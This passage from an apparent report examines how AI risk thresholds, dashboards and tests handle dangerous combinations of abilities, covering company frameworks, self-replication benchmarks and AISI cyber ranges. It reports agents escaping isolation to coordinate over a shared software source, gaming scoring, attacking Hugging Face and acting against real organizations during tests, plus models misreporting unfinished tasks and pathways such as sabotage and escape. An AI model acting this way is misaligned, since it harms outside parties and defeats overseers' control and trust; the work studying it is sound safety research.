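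The case for such a sample is stronger if governments or developers use ratings to decide who gets access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework would restrict access to each biological AI tool according to its risk level. If an index rated a tool too low because it ignored agents, the tool would be available to people who shouldn't have it. Many tools are already open source, and a developer can't take back the copies after discovering the mistake.

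### Keeping the ratings current

RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* sets out plans for a continuously updated website. Automated searches would look for new tools, and a language model would read their technical descriptions and help sort them for expert review. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get more detail. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate risk and suggest safeguards based on the model characteristics and release choices that developers enter. RAND stresses that the calculator wouldn't certify a tool as safe.

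Continuous updating would correct ratings that go out of date when a tool improves or becomes freely available. It would help less with agents if the observatory kept assessing each tool alone. The planned criteria are a tool's capabilities, its accessibility and its potential for misuse, and RAND doesn't list the skill of available agents as a separate factor. The calculator could include this factor through questions about whether an agent can call the tool and what else that agent can access.

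The observatory would also need to watch for new general models, because a much better one could change the ratings of hundreds of old biological tools at once. A search for new biological tools would miss such a release. RAND could keep a fixed set of tools and rerun the same tests on them with each major new model. If the results jumped, its experts would know to review the ratings, including those of tools whose code hadn't changed in years.

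## Capability thresholds at frontier AI companies and in law

If a new general model can make hundreds of older tools more dangerous, its developer's rating of it before release matters a lot. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or halt.

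Developers usually compare each of a model's abilities with its own threshold, and crossing any one threshold is enough to require action. They don't add up the ratings, so a model's weak knowledge of chemistry doesn't offset its expert hacking ability. But a model just below every threshold may trigger no action, even if its abilities are dangerous in combination.

### How the frameworks combine their ratings

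OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, lists what a High rating requires:

| Category | Precautions at High |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if outsiders can use the model |
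| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

Misalignment here means a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The precautions in each row depend only on that row's rating.

OpenAI also studies some abilities that have no such thresholds yet. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists working alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards, among others. These abilities matter largely because of how they affect the tracked ones. A model that can break into computers is more worrying if it can also work for days without help, and if a model underperforms on purpose, all its other ratings are less reliable.

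A single threshold can also combine several factors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them, or that needed constant guidance, would not meet this description. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that sets this threshold.

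Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, has four thresholds, each with its own precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. The other two cover misalignment and automated research.

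The misalignment threshold is a pathway rule. It applies to AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive.

Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Because "moderate" is enough, a model doesn't have to be exceptional at anything to cross this threshold. Two of the conditions aren't abilities, so Anthropic could cross the threshold just by giving an existing model more access.

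Anthropic would cross its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double the normal rate and automation was plausibly a major cause. The second route requires both conditions because progress could also double in speed for other reasons, such as more staff or more computing power.

Anthropic also says that automated research, one of its capability thresholds, could make every other threat develop much faster. Once that threshold is reached, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments while also being good at deception, so Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

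Crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

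Google DeepMind's framework also sets separate "critical capability levels" for different dangers. In its 2025 versions, one level for deceptive models requires both situational awareness and stealth. Under its 2025 framework, Meta instead starts with scenarios for a catastrophe and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. In the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, risk assessment combines a model's abilities with where people use it and who might misuse it. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits.

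Lawmakers have mostly let companies choose how to combine risk ratings. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds, but it doesn't specify how to combine ratings. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers who sign it set tiers for each risk, then judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. They can consider combinations when they judge overall risk, but the Code has no formula for doing so.

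These frameworks usually call for action when any single threshold is met, and some thresholds include a combination of factors. None of the frameworks relies on a points total.

### Two models that need different rules

Suppose a company rates its models from 0 to 4 on hacking, working unsupervised, biology and persuasion. Model X scores 3 on all four. Model Y scores 4 on biology and 0 on the others. Suppose also that a model scoring at least 3 on both hacking and unsupervised work could break into computers and keep spreading after its user had stopped watching.

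| Rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Any single rating of 4 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Total of at least 10 | Flagged (12) | Not flagged (4) |
| Hacking and unsupervised work both at least 3 | Flagged | Not flagged |

The threshold of 4 flags Y but misses X, whose capabilities are spread more evenly. The total flags X instead, because Y's three zeros offset its 4 in biology. If a 4 in biology means that the model can guide a novice through making a weapon, missing Y would be a disaster. The pathway rule flags X for the right reason, but the company would still need a threshold for biology to catch Y.

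The total can also miss the hacking pathway, since a model with 3 for hacking, 3 for unsupervised work and 0 for the rest scores only 6. The total flags X partly because of its biology and persuasion ratings, which are unrelated to the danger.

The company could keep its single thresholds and add the pathway as an override rule. Of the 625 possible sets of ratings, 369 include a 4 and are already flagged, and the override would add only 16 more. Lowering all four thresholds to 3 would also catch X, but it would flag 544 sets.

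A points score can represent this combined rule exactly. The company gives 2 points for any 4, 1 point for a 3 in hacking or unsupervised work, and 0 for every other rating, then flags any model with 2 or more points. But if a 3 in both biology and persuasion were also dangerous, the four-factor proof would apply and no choice of points would work.

### Warnings about combined abilities

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to evaluate how capabilities interact. They point out that risk categories overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model in a cyberattack. But they mainly discuss interactions between separate models, such as when one model's output becomes another's input. They cite a finding that a group of open-source models did better on various tasks than single models with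 specialized training. This is a good reason to test models together, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do about two moderate abilities in one model.

Their advice on safety margins is more useful for that. They recommend setting thresholds well below the level at which harm becomes severe, and suggest about halfway to human expert level for a model that anyone will be able to download. They also want small increases in a dangerous ability to trigger a search for others, without necessarily stopping the model's release. A company could apply this by setting two thresholds for each ability. A rating of 3 would require more tests, including tests of abilities in combination, and a 4 would require safeguards. The company would then test Model X further without having to treat all 544 sets of ratings as emergencies.

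Raman and colleagues also give a good argument for acting on one ability alone. They recommend a conservative threshold for knowledge of how to make a weapon, even if a novice seems to have almost no chance of getting the materials, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. When a danger needs several factors and a developer can measure only one, a strict limit on that one may be the best rule available.

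Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace possible routes from AI to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They list factors such as capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards. They join some of these with plus signs, which they explain mean a combination of properties, not numerical addition. They also argue that an AI system doesn't have to surpass humans in every area to be hard to control. More limited systems can cause problems if people use them widely or connect them to important decisions.

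Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single formula that multiplies all the factors, because different routes to harm need different formulas. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, but a formula that multiplies by autonomy would give that misuse a score near zero. They explain why combinations could matter, but their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a threshold would miss a dangerous combination.

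### Do abilities rise together?

Defenders of simpler rules can reply that models like Y hardly exist. A model that improves at coding usually also improves at biology and mathematics, so its score on one ability, or its total score, may be a fair guide to each of its abilities.

If abilities always rose together, the company's successive models would score 0 on everything, then 1 on everything, and so on up to 4. A cut-off of 3 for hacking, a cut-off of 12 for the total score, and the pathway rule would all flag the same model first, so a rule based on hacking alone would work as well as a pathway rule.

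The threshold still has to be set correctly. A company that acts only when a score reaches 4 would release model X, which has four 3s. The more closely abilities rise together, the more models resemble X, and a high threshold for each ability misses these models. The reply therefore supports using a total, or a single threshold set low enough, but weakens the case for a threshold of 4.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analyzed benchmark scores in 2025 and found evidence of a general factor, a single dimension that explained much of the difference between models. The remaining differences also showed a pattern. Anthropic's models tended to be better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and at interpreting images, than their general level would suggest.

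A strong correlation across many models can also hide a weak one among the models that a company has to compare. Suppose each ability is the sum of a general level and a separate part of its own, and that this separate part has a variance of 1. Across several years of models, the general level might have a variance of 9. The correlation between two abilities is then

9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

Among this month's best models, the general level varies much less. If its variance is 0.25, the correlation is

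0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

The general factor reliably distinguishes a new model from one released three years ago, but it may be of little use for judging which of two new models has the more dangerous pair of abilities.

Developers can also deliberately break the correlation between abilities. For example, removing dangerous biology from the training data may produce a model that is excellent at coding and poor at biology. Some factors that matter, such as access to important systems, aren't abilities. More capable models probably get more access because they are more useful in those systems, but a company can grant or remove that access within hours.

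The correlation between abilities is a good reason to use general capability to decide which models to examine closely, but a weaker reason to skip tests of particular combinations.

### A composite score for the EU's four risks

Some outside groups do combine everything into one number. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that rates 18 models on the four risks named in the EU Code, using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The dashboard is a research project, and its creators don't present it as a measure of legal compliance.

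Each model gets a safety score s from 0 to 100, based on how well it behaves in the tests. Users can then choose how much to count the model's general capability, c, against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher score is better. The score depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on lack of capability at w = 1. It is a weighted product, so it ranks models in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of its factors.

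At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60 gets √(90 × 40) = 60. A model with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 40 also gets √(60 × 60) = 60. Whether they should get the same score depends on how safety and capability together affect harm.

Suppose harm requires both the ability to do damage and a tendency to misbehave. A crude measure of risk would then be capability times the shortfall in safety, divided by 100. The table applies it to these two models and to two extreme, invented ones:

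| Model | Safety | Capability | Dashboard score (higher is better) | Crude risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and fairly safe | 90 | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Less capable and less safe | 60 | 40 | 60 | 16 |
| Extremely capable and perfectly safe | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Badly behaved but useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the crude measure, the second model is more than twice as risky as the first. The last two models pose no risk, but they get the worst possible dashboard score. Multiplication doesn't represent the interaction here because the formula multiplies the absence of each factor, not its presence. It therefore gives a low score if *either* factor is bad, while a combination danger requires *both* to be bad.

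The third model's low score is defensible. A perfect test result doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in use, since an attacker might find a way around its refusals, and a very capable model could then do enormous damage. The fourth model's score is harder to justify, because a model that can do nothing is no threat however badly it behaves.

The choice of w can also reverse a ranking. At w = 0.25, the first model scores 73 and the second still scores 60. At w = 0.75, the first falls to 49, below the second. Emmerson and colleagues let users change w with a slider, which makes it obvious that the ranking depends on an assumption. But in their survey of 21 users, only 10 said they understood what the scores don't represent.

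The dashboard also lets a company's strength on one of the four risks offset its weakness on another. In the published overview, each company's overall score matches the plain average of its four category scores. xAI gets 59.6 overall and the Chinese company Z.ai gets 59.3. But xAI scores 10 points higher on cyberattacks and nearly 7 points lower on manipulation, so someone worried about manipulation would learn little from the overall scores.

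Users can switch from average to worst-case scores. Emmerson and colleagues test each item in five altered forms, four with changes such as different wording and one set in a realistic work scenario. The worst-case score is the average, across items, of each item's lowest score on the five forms. This lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

The drop may come from random failures rather than from a weakness to some kinds of request. If a model failed 5 percent of the time at random, its average would be 95, but it would pass all five versions of an item only 77 percent of the time, a drop of 18 points. The worst-case score is still informative, because an attacker who can keep trying will benefit from random failures too. But it only stops good results from offsetting bad ones among versions of the same item, so a good result on one item or risk can still make up for a bad result on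 another.

### Anthropic's linked claims

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic argues for its conclusions step by step instead of calculating a score. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the report's section on misalignment. Anthropic describes eight pathways to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping to outside computers. It then makes eight numbered claims about why the risk is low.

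The report does define a total, the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that nobody manages to prevent. It divides this total into harm through the eight pathways, harm through pathways that Anthropic hasn't thought of, and harm from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. Harm through the eight pathways comes from three kinds of misalignment, and for each kind the expected harm is a product of three terms. Anthropic rates most of the terms in words:

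| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Harm it would cause | Chance that the harm goes unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | Low | Low | Low |

This has the same structure as the formula that worked for the building manager, propane × flames + bleach × descaler. Anthropic multiplies the three terms within each row because a catastrophe needs all of them, and adds the rows because any one row would be enough. Within a row, a low rating can offset a high one, which is reasonable here because even misalignment that is known to exist adds little risk if it causes little harm.

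The ratings in different columns may not be independent, though. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the methods Anthropic uses to check and correct them. Several later claims depend on it, because they use the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as evidence that there isn't any. If Claim 1 is wrong, severe misalignment is more likely to exist and Anthropic is less likely to stop it.

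Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, severe misalignment has a 2 percent chance, and so does Anthropic failing to stop the harm. If it is false, both chances are 80 percent. Each chance averages about 10 percent across the two cases, and multiplying the averages gives about 1 percent. But the actual chance of both is 6.4 percent, nearly all of it from the case where Claim 1 is false. A reader who saw "low" in both columns and multiplied would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost seven.

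Some of the claims depend on several steps that must all work. For many threats inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then stop the harm. If each of these four steps had a 90 percent chance of working, given that the earlier ones had worked, at least one would fail about a third of the time.

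The argument also depends on the list of pathways being complete, as with any tool that scores pathways. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's eight pathways are sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds this unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others. The total includes a term for unlisted pathways, which a plain checklist would leave out, but Anthropic has little evidence for rating that term low.

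Linked claims are easier to challenge than a single score, because a reviewer can dispute one step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of that report, and on five passages that the public version leaves out. But linked claims take more space to set out than a score. The August report has 186 pages, and few people will check every step.

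OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue certain large training runs. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

Assessing risk also requires knowing which safeguards are working. Anthropic's precautions for its lower weapons threshold include classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. The August report disclosed that these had not been running on some of the company's own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Most news coverage focused on misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its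 risk rating from "very low" to "low". The gap was dangerous only in combination with the models' knowledge of biology, and a rating of that knowledge would have been the same with the filters on or off.

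## Testing AI models for dangerous abilities that work together

Developers have to test a model to know whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Most tests of dangerous abilities are component tests, which measure one ability or one step of a longer task. An end-to-end test covers all the steps and conditions of the task together. Component tests are cheaper and easier to interpret, but a model may do much better or much worse on the whole task than developers would expect from its component scores.

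### Splitting a task into parts

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of how to test for these dangers. It advises developers to find out both what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous abilities a model might have, including hacking, deception, long-term planning and spreading copies of itself.

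Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several of these abilities at once, and called for research into which combinations would be worst. Nine abilities form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities together were enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. This is a pathway rule, so testers can apply it only if they know which abilities each harm requires.

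Testers usually start with a harm, list everything a model would have to do to cause it, and test each item separately. If the model can't do one of them, they infer that it probably can't cause the harm.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used this approach to study whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI's *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, a method that engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. It splits the task into four requirements:

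| Requirement | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the files that make up the model out of a protected environment |
| Installation | Run itself on new machines |
| Resources | Get the money or computing power to run the copies |
| Persistence | Keep the copies running and out of human control |

AISI divided these further into 20 families of tasks, such as opening a simulated account with a cloud computing company, and tested seven leading models. The score for each task was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. The models were good at using computing providers' websites, but they all failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching ID card, and they struggled to set up copies that would last.

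AISI concluded that no model was likely to be able to replicate itself, because none could yet do every part of the task. It did not claim that a model that passed every part could do the whole task.

### How results for the parts can mislead

An agent can score 50 percent on a test like this even if most of its attempts fail. If 6.7 percent of its attempts succeed, and the attempts are independent, it has an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On a task with four parts of this difficulty, an agent with one attempt at each part would succeed about once in 50,000 tries, while an agent with ten attempts at each would succeed once in 16. The component scores are the same in both cases. The difference depends on whether a failed attempt ends the task, which a test of a single part can't show.

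A model could also pass every component test but lack other abilities that the whole task may need, such as noticing that an earlier step went wrong and going back to fix it.

Failing a component test can be misleading too, because a model may be able to reach the same result without the missing ability. For example, a person could get past the identity check on an agent's behalf. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply what a model lacks. A tester who lists only one way to meet a requirement can therefore miss a danger.

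A model may also fail a test of something it can do. In the replication tests, some models reported tasks as finished when they had taken no action, and others detected that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Sometimes a model fails because nobody has found the right prompt. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could make it much better at some tasks.

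Even a correct result can go out of date. AISI expected newer models to do much better on the identity check because image generators had improved since the test. An argument that rests on one missing ability fails as soon as a model gains that ability or somebody else provides it.

### Cyber ranges

Hacking is a good subject for comparing component and end-to-end tests because testers have used both. The usual component test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden data. The end-to-end test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely represented defenders' monitoring.

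One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

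The model's 3 completions in 10 runs would have been hard to predict from its 73 percent success rate on expert challenges. If every step were as difficult as an expert challenge and the model had one attempt at each, multiplying the success rates for all 32 steps would predict one completion in about 24,000 runs. Completing the range in 3 of 10 runs would take an average success rate of about 96 percent per step. Many of the steps were probably easier than the expert challenges, and a model in a range can often try again after a mistake.

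Results on the ranges then improved quickly:

| Reported | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
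| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all of the institute's longest single tasks, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to tell which model was better or how much either could still improve. It could still use the ranges for this, although ten attempts are too few to be sure that a difference between 6 and 3 isn't due to chance.

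The Zero Energy test has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

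The Last Ones tested whether a model could complete a sequence of steps that the test's designers had chosen. In Zero Energy, the two models put together routes that the designers had not planned. An end-to-end test can therefore reveal new routes as well as check known ones.

Zorz explains that a mistake in the setup of Zero Energy's network let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines outside them. This makes the range slightly weaker evidence about well-defended networks. But real networks also contain mistakes, and this shortcut is a good example of a substitute route, because a model that was bad at the skipped step could still have succeeded.

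The security company Irregular found a similar gap between tests of single skills and tests on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The two models were much closer on most of the single-skill tests, scoring 100 and 94 percent on one, for example, and 52 and 51 percent on another. Someone who saw only those scores would have expected a small difference on real systems too. However, this doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra's advantage comes from combining skills, because the challenges on real systems may also be harder in other ways, and when one model already scores 94 percent on a test, another can't score much higher.

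### What end-to-end tests leave out

An end-to-end test includes only the conditions its designers build into it. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. It also had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off one security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. These gaps probably made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run company. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do. But a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

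A failure in an end-to-end test can also be hard to interpret. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but when Mythos Preview failed it in April, the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. To measure that skill, a tester could start the model after the point where it got stuck. AISI already does something similar in its earlier ranges, where the attacker starts with access to the network. Component tests can also show which part of a task caused the failure.

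Realistic tests can be dangerous themselves. In July 2026 the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access that the institute introduced before resuming most of its work.

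Those limits were a sensible response, but they make it harder to study any danger that depends on internet access. Testers face the same problem with any danger that comes from a combination of conditions. If a harm needs five conditions, a test with four of them may show nothing, and a test with all five may cause the harm. A simulated internet can help, as long as agents behave the same way there as on the real one.

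### The two-by-two test

The simplest way to find out whether two factors work together is to test all four combinations of having them or not. Suppose testers give an agent the same difficult task many times. In some runs it has a set of specialist tools, in some it has notes from earlier attempts, and in others it has both or neither. These are invented success rates:

| | No notes | Notes |
|---|---|---|
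| **No tools** | 2% | 4% |
| **Tools** | 5% | 40% |

On the additive scale, the interaction is

40 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 33 percentage points.

The tools alone add 3 percentage points and the notes alone add 2, so adding these effects predicts a success rate of 7 percent. Multiplying the ratios predicts 2 × 2.5 × 2, or 10 percent. The actual rate is 40 percent, far above both predictions. Unlike asbestos and smoking, then, these aids interact on both scales. A developer who tested each aid alone would see two small improvements and might reasonably conclude that neither mattered.

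Testers could detect an interaction this large with a study of moderate size. With 100 runs of each combination, the standard error of the interaction is about 6 points, so an interaction of 33 points would be clear. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 13 points, so the testers could be fairly sure that the aids worked together but unsure how strongly. If each run cost $168, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the larger study would cost about $67,000 and the smaller one about $13,000.

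The task has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement when the agent has both aids. Suppose the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time with neither aid and 90 percent with either one. Its success rate with both can't exceed 100 percent, so the interaction can't be higher than 100 − 90 − 90 + 60 = −20 points. The aids would seem to interfere with each other even if they worked perfectly together on harder tasks. Many component tests are now too easy, because the best models solve nearly all of them.

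The same design works for a person using a model. Testers could compare novices and experts, each with and without the model's help, to see which group gains more. The Zero Energy study did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Testers could also compare an agent with and without a biological tool.

Testers can easily remove tools, notes or internet access, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models with and without such additions. But testers can't switch off a model's ability to plan. Comparing two models with different planning skills doesn't solve the problem, because the models will differ in many other ways.

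Testers can supply an ability the agent lacks, for example by giving it an expert's plan, and see whether it succeeds more often. If its success rate rises from 2 to 40 percent, poor planning was probably the main obstacle, and a future model that plans better may not need the help. Testing planning alone would show that the agent plans poorly, but not how much this lowers its success rate.

### Test plans that cover many combinations

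Two-by-two tests become impractical when there are many factors. Ten conditions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Software engineers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and have developed test plans that cover every small group of settings without testing every combination.

Take the lethal trifecta, the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent. Four runs are enough to cover every pair of them:

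| Run | Private data | Outside text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two columns, the four runs include every possibility: both off, both on, and each one on alone. A tester using this plan would find any problem that two of the conditions could cause. But no run has all three conditions on, so the tester would miss the data theft, which needs all of them. A plan is reliable only for combinations up to the size it covers.

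Larger plans save more work. In an example from LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing*, 13 runs cover every three-way setting of ten on/off options. There are 120 groups of three options, each with eight settings, which makes 960 settings to cover. Each run covers 120 of them, one per group. At least eight runs would be necessary even if none overlapped, so 13 is close to the minimum.

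A plan like this is useful only if most failures involve few factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that this was true of software in several fields. NIST, where this research took place, says that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that larger combinations cause progressively fewer. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six factors. LogiGear Magazine reports that three-way tests detected roughly 90 percent of the bugs in each of four studies.

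Kuhn and colleagues claim that if every fault in a program is triggered by at most three factors, testing every combination of three factors is as good as testing everything. They limit this claim to factors with only a few possible values, and they assume that the program's behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events.

AI agents often break both conditions. A user can word a request in countless ways, and a small change in wording may affect the result. An agent also takes a long sequence of actions, each of which depends on what happened before. For example, two tools might be dangerous only if the agent uses them in a particular order, and a test plan that only makes both tools available may never produce that order.

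An agent's behaviour also varies between runs with identical settings. In the hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times, about 8 percent of the runs went wrong. If every run had that chance of going wrong, a tester would have a 92 percent chance of missing the problem in a single run and would need about 35 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A plan with 13 settings would then require 455 runs, while testing all 1,024 combinations as thoroughly would require almost 36,000.

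When a run goes wrong, the tester still has to find out why. Each of the 13 runs includes one setting for each of the 120 groups of three, so a single bad result has many possible causes. The tester can narrow them down by comparing the failed run with runs that went well, and then use a two-by-two test on the most likely pair.

So these plans are a good way to explore combinations of tools, permissions and safeguards, as long as testers repeat each setting. But testers need some other way to decide which factors to list, because a plan that covers every combination of ten known conditions will still miss a danger that depends on an eleventh.

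### Agents that share a message board

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated. But they could all install software from the same internal source, and some noticed traces of other agents there and used it to leave messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring system. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

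The agents divided the work. One of them assigned jobs to others and, while it was active, sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

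At least three factors coincided: many agents, a shared channel for messages, and enough network access to reach an outside company. A simple model shows why the number of agents and the channel can interact so strongly. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a useful trick. The table gives the average number of agents that end up knowing it:

| | No shared channel | Shared channel |
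|---|---|---|
| **1 agent** | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **1,200 agents** | 1.2 | 839 |

A shared channel doesn't help a single agent. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one discovers the trick, and if they share a channel, all of them can then use it. The interaction between the number of agents and the channel is about 838 agents. A component test of one agent's skill would give the same result in all four cases (one agent or 1,200, with or without a channel), because no agent is more skilled than before.

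Tests of single agents could still have given some warning by measuring how well an agent hacks and how long it persists. A test with an impossible task could also have shown whether an agent would try to cheat or go beyond its instructions. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks.

But a single agent could not have found traces of other agents, delegated work, or risked its own score to help a group. A test of one agent also could not have shown that the barrier between agents would fail, since the barrier matters only when there are other agents.

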